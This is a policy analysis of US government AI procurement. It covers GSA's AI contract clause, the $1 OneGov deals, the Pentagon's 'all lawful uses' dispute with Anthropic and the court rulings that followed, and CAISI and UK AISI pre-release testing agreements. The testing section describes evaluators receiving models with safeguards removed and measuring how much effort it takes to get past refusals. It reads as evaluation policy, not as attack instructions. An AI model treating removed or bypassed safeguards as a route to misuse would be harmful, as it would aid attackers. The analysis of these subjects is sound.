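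GSA has not made its reasoning easy to check. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, Koses (2026), the agency's senior procurement executive, says that GSA doesn't expect to publish line-by-line changes and encourages the public to compare versions with AI tools. Comparing versions doesn't explain why GSA made the changes. When the FAR Council revised its market research rule in 2022, it published replies to comments, including a reply to a request it rejected. GSA could also publish replies to comments during its formal rulemaking.

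ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that, according to the memo, GSA approved the section on language models in July, before comments closed. GSA probably had not settled the text by then, because the final clause includes changes that suppliers requested in August. The July date may belong to a large batch of other rule changes that Koses signed on July 16.

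The consultation probably protected well against private favors to one company, but it was less effective for finding out what buyers needed to know.

### Why ordinary commercial terms limit disclosure

Goodwin, policy director at the Center for Progressive Reform, and Salem, a student at Stanford, argue that the problem is more fundamental than any clause. They begin with SweetREX, an AI tool that the Department of Government Efficiency used to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations. Google's Gemini provided most of its capability. Staff who disagreed with one of the tool's recommendations had to justify their view in writing.

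Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that changes a regulation must explain its decision, and it may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. A model may have picked up such factors, like sexist assumptions, from its training data. Goodwin and Salem therefore say that agencies and courts need at least information about how the model was trained.

Agencies usually buy models under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers commercial products. Under Part 12, an agency may ask for broader rights than other customers get, but the supplier doesn't have to grant them. Ordinary customers don't get training data, weights or audit logs, so an agency has little power to demand them. Goodwin and Salem conclude that an agency generally can't buy a model this way, use it to write regulations and still comply with the Administrative Procedure Act.

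They don't think GSA can fix this by adding a clause to a commercial purchase, which they compare to painting a crumbling house. When AI will support important decisions, they want agencies to use Part 15, the rules for negotiated purchases, so that they can bargain over training information and audits. They accept that this would be slower, and that the commercial purchasing rules in Part 12 are fine for routine goods.

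The history of GSA's clause partly supports Goodwin and Salem. Palantir, a supplier, made nearly the same legal point when it told GSA that the agency's terms were "fundamentally incompatible with customary practices" in the commercial market. GSA then reduced what it required suppliers to disclose about their models. But the final clause still overrides suppliers' standard terms, including on who owns government data. This suggests that Part 12 is a weaker barrier than Goodwin and Salem believe when GSA insists on a term.

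Part 15 would give agencies more room to negotiate, but a developer could still refuse, and a reseller still wouldn't have the training data. An agency must buy a commercial product where practicable, so it would have to explain why ordinary terms don't meet its needs. For a tool that drafts regulations, the agency could say that it must be able to defend the result in court, but it couldn't make that argument for a writing assistant.

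Training information might also help less than Goodwin and Salem hope. A list of datasets can show that a model was trained on prejudiced material, but not whether that material affected a particular recommendation. They cite a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because its evaluations of candidates were biased by gender. An agency could look for similar bias by giving a model pairs of cases that differ only in the applicant's sex. The agency wouldn't need the developer's secrets for this, but it would need permission to test the model before signing a contract.

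### The OneGov deals

OneGov is GSA's program for negotiating with software companies on behalf of the whole government. In August 2025 GSA announced that agencies could buy OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for $1 each, as Edwards (2025) describes in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*. Both offers were for one year. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency, and xAI offered 18 months of Grok for 42 cents.

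GSA agreed on these terms in direct talks with each company, without first inviting developers to compete. The public had no draft to comment on. As a result, it is much harder to tell what each company asked for than it is with the clause.

Direct talks had one advantage for disclosure, which was that GSA was dealing with developers rather than resellers. The Coalition later suggested that GSA negotiate government terms with the leading developers and publish a list of the developers it had accepted, so that each contractor wouldn't have to negotiate those terms itself. This could get agencies better information, but it would give the listed companies an advantage over any developer that GSA had not yet approached.

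In the summer of 2026, FedScoop reported that the deals for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would expire the following month and that millions of federal employees had been using the three products. It is unclear what prices agencies paid afterward or how many held a competition.

### Do the discounts create dependence?

Tillipman has warned that preferred partnerships can deepen lock-in. GW Law lists her 2026 article on the subject, *Twenty-Five Cent AI: The Hidden Costs of Promotional AI Deals*. The criticism is that agencies come to depend on a product before any company has had to compete for their business. Edwards similarly writes that the $1 deals concentrate power in a few companies and could leave the government reliant on them when something goes wrong.

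GSA argues that the deals save money and give every agency access on the same terms, including small agencies that could never have negotiated a good price. Several rival developers also made offers at about the same time, so no company had exclusive access. GSA runs a site called USAi where agencies can try different models, and it has a separate arrangement with CAISI on evaluation. An agency that tries several products for a year may write a better solicitation than one that has seen only demonstrations.

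The discounts save money at first, but a fair comparison has to include the price after they end. Suppose 5,000 HHS employees use a chatbot for a year at almost no cost, and the developer then asks for $20 per person per month, or $1.2 million a year. HHS could switch to a competitor, but it would have to retrain staff, rebuild any connections to its own systems and rewrite instructions that employees had refined for the first product. The developer can charge more than its rivals as long as the difference is smaller than the cost of switching.

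A very low price can also weaken the usual checks, because a $1 order falls far below the dollar threshold for market research in Part 10. If the $1 chatbot is on a governmentwide contract, Part 10's order of priority also puts it ahead of a small developer's better billing model, and the small developer can't afford to give its product away for a year.

The danger is probably modest for a general writing assistant, because employees can learn a new one fairly quickly. It is greater when an agency builds a model into its systems for handling claims or storing records. Palantir's NHS contract, which grew from a £1 deal during the pandemic, shows how valuable a cheap first deal can be for a supplier whose software becomes part of an organization's work.

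The final clause came more than a year after the first discounts, and GSA is adding it to Schedule contracts in stages. The June draft included a right to export government data in standard formats, without extra charges that would obstruct a move to another service. This is a useful protection against dependence on one supplier. The Coalition wanted suppliers to be able to charge for exports that their standard tools don't provide. That may be fair for unusual requests, but an agency should know the price before staff start using the product.

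For the next discount deal, GSA could agree on the renewal price at the start and publish it. It could also require each agency to compare at least two products on its own cases before the offer ends, and give other bidders the results they need to compete. Agencies would keep the savings from the trial, and developers that couldn't afford to give away a year of service could still win the paid contract.

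## The Pentagon's negotiations with AI developers, 2025 to 2026

In the first draft of its AI clause, in March 2026, GSA claimed the right to use AI for any lawful government purpose. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been asking developers for a similar term since fall 2025. Its talks with Anthropic over that term ended with the company excluded from defense work.

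### Other transaction agreements

An other transaction agreement (OT) is a US government agreement that is exempt from most of the regulations governing standard procurement contracts. Congress created these agreements so that agencies could do research and build prototypes with companies that avoid ordinary government contracts, often because they dislike the accounting rules or the government's claims on their intellectual property. A commercial product adapted for military use can count as a prototype, so a language model can qualify.

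The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) doesn't apply to other transactions (OTs), so the Defense Department doesn't have to follow Part 10 on market research, publish the FAR's notices or hold a full and open competition. By statute it must still use competitive procedures for prototypes "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves officials a lot of discretion. A developer that loses has little recourse, because the Government Accountability Office generally reviews only whether the agency was entitled to use an OT, and judges have disagreed about which OT disputes they can hear. The Procurement Integrity Act does cover prototype agreements, so an official can't pass one developer's price to another.

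For AI, the main attractions of an OT are speed and the freedom to negotiate every term. If the department selects a company competitively to build a prototype and the company completes it successfully, the department can buy the finished product without another competition. The talks before a prototype award can therefore decide a much larger purchase later. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes a drawback of this freedom. The FAR supplies standard clauses and a procedure for disputes, but the parties to an OT have only the protections they thought to negotiate.

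### The awards of July 2025

In July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic's was a two-year prototype other transaction (OT) agreement, according to Tillipman.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of Anthropic's dealings with the department. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The department gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin does not explain how officials compared the four developers with each other or with anyone else. A smaller developer that wanted such an agreement would have had few ways to make officials explain their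 choices.

The permitted uses were already settled when the department made the award. Anthropic's usage policy for defense work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and, by January 2026, offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The two sides soon needed an agreed procedure for changing the limits, but Lin does not describe one.

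### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025, the department and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

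On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a strategy memo. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this second instruction covers a model's built-in refusals as well as its contract terms.

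The memo also weakened the checks officials normally make before using a product. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the strategy, says Hegseth classed security authorizations, testing and contracting processes as "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board could waive. The commentary calls this a procurement integrity risk because the department is also losing the experienced buyers who would have to judge when a waiver is safe. Part of the disagreement with Anthropic was about whether Claude was reliable enough for certain uses, and testing was the obvious way to settle that.

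Between December 4 and March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. He also warned that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

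The emails were respectful, but both sides also made their case in public. Amodei published a long essay in January and gave an interview to the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

They met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

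### The ban and the talks that continued

On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that depended on it six months to stop. Hegseth followed with a post directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to military work.

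Michael signed a four-page justification on March 2, Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received a letter on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Civilian agencies complied quickly. GSA suspended Claude on its USAi trial site on the day of Trump's post. HHS announced that it would disable Claude and told its staff to look for alternatives. Neither agency's work involved autonomous weapons, and a civilian office that had built a service on Claude would have lost access because of talks it had no part in.

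### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which the two sides had negotiated in a few days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called it "rushed" and said it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI did not disclose whether the deal was an OT, an ordinary contract or something else, and published only some of the wording.

According to Tillipman, the published terms start from "any lawful use" and then refer to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. After public criticism, Altman posted amendments on March 2. Under one, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. OpenAI also said that defense intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services.

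OpenAI's limits cover much the same subjects as Anthropic's, but Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions, while OpenAI left the government to interpret the law. Tillipman notes that the word "intentionally" might allow surveillance that is a by-product of another task. OpenAI relies mainly on technical protections. It says it will run the model only in the cloud, with its own filters, which it can update.

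It is unclear whether Anthropic could have had the same deal as OpenAI. Hegseth's memo set one baseline for every supplier. But OpenAI kept filters that could block a lawful request, although the memo told officials to avoid such limits, and it got an extra clause on surveillance within days. An agency that changes its requirements during a FAR competition normally tells all the bidders, but in separate private talks a developer learns what its competitor obtained only if somebody publishes it.

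In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on its classified networks for lawful operational purposes. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection.

### Who should decide what is permitted

The government argues that the law and elected officials set the limits on what the military may do, and that a supplier that adds its own limits takes part of that decision away from them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, makes the more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces an operational risk if a vendor can withhold or alter an important technology,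 even if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

This is a good reason not to buy a product and to keep it out of systems that contractors build for the military. An officer needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work, and nobody can negotiate an exception for every situation in advance. The same concern is a much weaker reason to ban the product at a housing agency or to order a contractor to stop using Claude in its own accounts department.

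Amodei said that the military makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he says the limits concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Michael disputes this. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 4 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, the distinction is less clear than Amodei suggests, because a request during a crisis would concern a particular operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy and this offer of exceptions.

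The reasons for Anthropic's two limits also differ in kind. A developer knows more than its customer about where its model fails, so Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons deserves weight, although better models or the department's own tests could make it outdated. The limit on surveillance was partly a judgment about what the law ought to forbid. Anthropic has no special authority to decide that for the country, but a seller can ordinarily refuse to supply a product for a purpose it objects to, and the buyer can go elsewhere.

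### Two court rulings

The department had issued designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On March 26, Lin blocked the bans and the designation before her while the California case continued. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

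| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law on defense systems, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
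| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Effect | Against this designation and the wider bans | The department may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defense work |

Lin relied heavily on timing. The department had accepted the two limits for about two years, and nobody there called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. In his justification, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that Michael's main technical fear, that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during an operation, was mistaken. Once the department has installed a model, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down.

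The government had dropped that claim by the time of the appeals ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas relied instead on what Anthropic could do while training a model. The company trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and he thought the department could reasonably fear that a defense system might "fail to engage". Motive did not matter under the 2018 law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to cover restrictions that a supplier builds in openly and in good faith.

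The department tests every new version of Claude before installing it, which reduces this risk. But a test can miss a rare refusal, so the fear had some basis. The more serious objection to the ruling is that it could affect many suppliers, because nearly every developer trains its model to refuse something. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

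Katsas and his colleague wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The statutes differ enough for both designation rulings to stand, but the judges' accounts of why the government acted are harder to reconcile.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s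 Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

Anthropic's exclusion from defense work remains in force. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him objecting that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. That description is broader than the two limits Anthropic kept in the talks.

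### What the threat did to candor

Before signing, a buyer wants a developer to disclose what its model can't or won't do. Several of Anthropic's disclosures and offers later became evidence against it. Katsas cited the company's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. In his memo, Michael described Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also cited a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection.

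If a supplier says its product will refuse certain orders, the department has to plan for that. But a developer that watched this dispute has a reason to say less about its model's limits, and the department would then discover those limits only when using the model.

There is some evidence of this effect, mostly from people with an interest in the case. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. These are fears, and nobody has shown that a specific supplier withheld a warning. The eight agreements of May 2026 show that large companies still wanted to work with the department, but they don't show what concerns the companies chose not to raise.

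The department could have reduced the damage by sending Anthropic its technical concerns before it acted. Lin found the company could readily have corrected the misunderstanding about access to installed models. The D.C. Circuit thought prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterward were enough. In the EU, after *Fabricom*, a buyer has to hear a company before excluding it over its preparatory work. That is a better rule for a question this technical, except in a real emergency. The eight days between the February meeting and Michael's "very close" email suggest the department had time to hear Anthropic first.

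### Military policy in private contracts

Tillipman argues that both sides were wrong to use contracts to set the rules for surveillance and autonomous weapons, a US approach she calls "regulation by contract". Each agreement binds only the government and the company that signed it, and they can change it without public debate. OpenAI's surveillance clause changed within days, and the public learned of the change from Altman's social media account.

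Contracts are also hard to enforce against a government at war. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms usually has to keep working and seek money later. Under an other transaction (OT) agreement, the supplier may not have even that remedy, because the law on contract disputes doesn't apply and a similar procedure exists only if the parties write one in. The supplier might be able to terminate the agreement, but the use it objected to will already have happened. If the model reaches the military through another company's platform, as Claude did through Palantir's, the limits on its use may be in a contract that the government never signed.

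Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions. Surveillance law already applies whatever a contract says, and Congress may take years to add to it. Until then, a negotiated limit could prevent some harm, particularly if the developer can enforce it with technical controls. But a developer can set terms only for its own model. After Anthropic refused to remove its limits, the department could turn to eight other suppliers, whereas a statute would have applied to all of them.

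## Government testing agreements with AI developers: CAISI and UK AISI

In the spring of 2026, while the Pentagon was shutting Anthropic out of defense work, the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, was renegotiating its access to the company's unreleased models. CAISI doesn't buy the models it examines, so most of the rules on early talks with suppliers don't apply to its agreements. The same is true of UK AISI.

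### From two memoranda to five agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was a memorandum of understanding, according to its parent agency NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024) reported that the agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

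In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a narrower purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained about regulation "under the guise of national security". Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reports that CAISI would still seek voluntary agreements with developers and would assess both American and foreign models.

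On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major US developer of frontier models now took part. However, Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

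NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes what the agreements allow:

- CAISI can test models before their release and assess them again afterward.
- Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Testing can take place in classified environments.
- Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes.

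By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that the developers had still not released.

NIST calls the 2026 documents "agreements" and doesn't specify their legal form. They may be memoranda like the first two, but outsiders can't tell whether any of the terms are binding. The announcement also omits how long CAISI keeps its access, who owns the results, and whether a developer can comment on or block a report. DSIT, by contrast, published the texts of its memoranda with AI companies. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

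### What the two sides must settle before a test

Suppose CAISI wants to know whether a developer's next model could help a criminal break into a water company's control systems. CAISI and the developer first have to agree on the scope of the test. The developer might propose a narrower question, such as whether the model can find known flaws in a piece of software. That is easier to score, but the results are weaker evidence about a real attack. The two sides also have to choose which version of the model to test and agree on what happens if the developer changes it during testing.

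If the model works as an agent, carrying out a series of actions by itself, the evaluators need a record of every step. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct could miss a serious mistake along the way. In the water company test, evaluators who recorded only that the break-in failed might miss that the model got through three of the four barriers.

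The developer and the government then discuss how much access the evaluators will get. A model that refuses to help with an attack may still be able to help, and a criminal who found a way around the refusal could use that ability. To let the evaluators measure the ability directly, the developer can switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, or supply a version that it hasn't trained to refuse. The evaluators still need the ordinary version to find out how much work it takes to get past the safeguards.

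A model without safeguards would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so both sides care about where it runs. The developer may prefer its own servers, where it can guard the weights and see every question the testers ask. CAISI may object, because its questions could reveal what the government knows about weaknesses in water systems. Running the model on a classified government computer keeps the questions from the developer, but requires the developer to trust the government's security.

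How long evaluators can test a model before release depends heavily on the release date. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. That maximum is close to what the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate, but evaluators have often had much less time.

The two sides must then decide who sees the results. CAISI says its agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so developers presumably hear about problems in time to fix some of them. A developer will also want to know which other agencies get the findings, and whether any of them regulates the company or might buy its model.

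A developer has a good case for commenting on a draft evaluation report, because its engineers may be the only people who notice if the evaluators used the wrong settings. But a long comment period can delay a critical report until after customers have adopted the model. A limit of perhaps ten days, with the developer's comments printed beside the findings, would keep most of the benefit. CAISI has not said what its agreements provide.

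Publication is the last step. In an early example from November 2024, the American and British institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They said the test covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They also said that Anthropic had received the findings before the model's release, and that the findings were preliminary because time and resources were limited. The memorandum behind the test stayed private, so readers could not tell whether Anthropic had asked to leave anything out.

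CAISI now publishes less than that. In June 2026, the administration stopped it from releasing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Congress began asking why in August, according to the Associated Press report in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Some findings still come out through the developers' documents. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that aren't listed, since its work may be classified and developers decide what goes into their cards. But the public has no way other than these cards to judge what CAISI's tests achieved.

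### Access depends on the developer's consent

An evaluator that writes a harsh report could lose access to the developer's next model. CAISI and UK AISI have no legal right to access if a company refuses, whereas the European AI Office can demand access to some models. No published evidence shows that CAISI or UK AISI has softened a finding to keep its access.

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business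 Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, and said the model was available only to a set of US organizations. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model.

UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. His answer is partly fair, because an institute with limited staff doesn't need to test every model if it sees the ones that mark a large advance, but de Zoete could not choose which ones those were.

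The Trump administration reversed its request in October, the Telegraph reported. Developers can again share models with UK AISI before release without going against the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

In practice, both institutes are protected because developers get something in return. UK AISI's experts find flaws that the companies' staff missed, and they do it for free. CAISI has less to offer. The Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer puts it at about $15 million this year, including a loan, and says UK AISI has more than three times the staff. CAISI does have some well-regarded specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models.

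The US government can also pressure developers by restricting or delaying their models. Earlier in 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A developer that has seen a competitor's product blocked has a strong reason to cooperate with any test the government proposes. But this pressure doesn't give the evaluator more influence. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline, and Transformer reports that the evaluation had little effect on a decision that senior officials and business leaders were fighting over.

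The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make it harder for an administration to close the center, but as Transformer describes the bill, CAISI would mostly go on doing what it does now. A broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, though not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

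### CAISI as industry's contact point

Lutnick has designated CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing, joint research and best practices on commercial AI. A developer with a worrying test result therefore knows which office to call for help. The same office also evaluates the developer's models.

Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research group, criticized this role when Lutnick announced it. She wrote that the earlier institute was supposed to work with academics and civil society as well as companies. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) also notes that CAISI is tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If CAISI found that an American model would be a real help to someone attacking a water company, a foreign regulator could cite the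 finding to justify a new rule, and CAISI would be expected to argue against the rule.

Evaluators from other agencies provide a partial safeguard. An expert from an intelligence agency doesn't answer to the Commerce Department and would probably notice if a report left out an embarrassing result. But there is no announced separation between the staff who manage relations with companies and those who write the findings. A firewall like those in the US procurement rules would work better here than it does for most contractors, because testing and liaison are different jobs.

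CAISI has responded publicly by stressing its methods. Chris Fall, its director when it announced the new agreements, said that "independent, rigorous measurement science" is essential to understanding frontier AI. His statement sets a standard for the work but doesn't explain how the center would resist a company or a minister who disliked the result. Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. The Energy, State and Defense departments have come up as alternatives.

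In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days in the job. Officials were worried about his connection to Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. He had given up his equity in the company to take the position, which is the usual remedy for a financial conflict of interest. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, so his removal may have had as much to do with politics as with ethics.

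Since then CAISI has moved closer to the president's staff. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is also acting director. The administration has renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

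Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. The British example suggests that it could. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister, and the institute seems to have more influence across government than CAISI does. The bigger problem in Washington is that CAISI no longer publishes its assessments, so if the White House did change a finding, nobody outside could compare it with the original.

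### The arrangement with the General Services Administration

On March 18, 2026, CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The agreement supports USAi, GSA's site for trying out AI models, which GSA has promoted as a way to explore AI "prior to making procurement decisions".

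Under the memorandum, CAISI will help GSA and other agencies work out how to measure a model's performance, security and usefulness in their staff's actual tasks. CAISI and GSA will also write guidelines for testing a model before an agency starts using it, and build tools for checking it later. GSA also says that CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests, and that other agencies will get checklists they can use themselves.

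A checklist from specialists with nothing to sell would serve the HHS office with the billing questions much better than a benchmark written by a developer that plans to bid.

Neither agency says that CAISI will pass on what it learns about a developer's unreleased models. But the same small center tests those models and advises GSA, and its staff can't forget what they learned in testing. Suppose a CAISI evaluator finds, in a test with safeguards removed, that one company's model is unusually good at planning cyberattacks. The next month, GSA asks her which security benchmark agencies should use. She could choose one that exposes that model's weakness without revealing anything confidential. She might be right to, since agencies ought to know about a serious flaw. The developer would still have lost sales because of a test it volunteered for, without being able to see or answer the evidence.

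Strictly separating the two jobs could also lead the government to buy a model that one of its own offices knew to be unsafe for the purpose. A better rule would let CAISI warn a buyer about a serious danger, tell the developer about the warning, and give the developer a chance to reply. For ordinary comparisons, GSA could run new tests on the versions agencies would buy, on the same terms for every supplier.

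Neither announcement contains a rule limiting the use of developers' results. The agencies answer that they are sharing methods, and GSA says the work reflects a commitment to transparency and strong standards. If the memorandum does contain such a limit, publishing the relevant paragraph would have no downside and might make companies more willing to hand over a model that lacks safeguards.

### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

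When CAISI announced the three new agreements, the administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review of models before release, but Trump chose a voluntary one. His executive order of June 2 rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance for AI models, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2026).

According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), Trump's order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, including a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, they had to design a framework under which developers could volunteer such models for review. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes access of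 up to 30 days before release. CAISI was not one of the three agencies, though it reportedly has a role in the framework.

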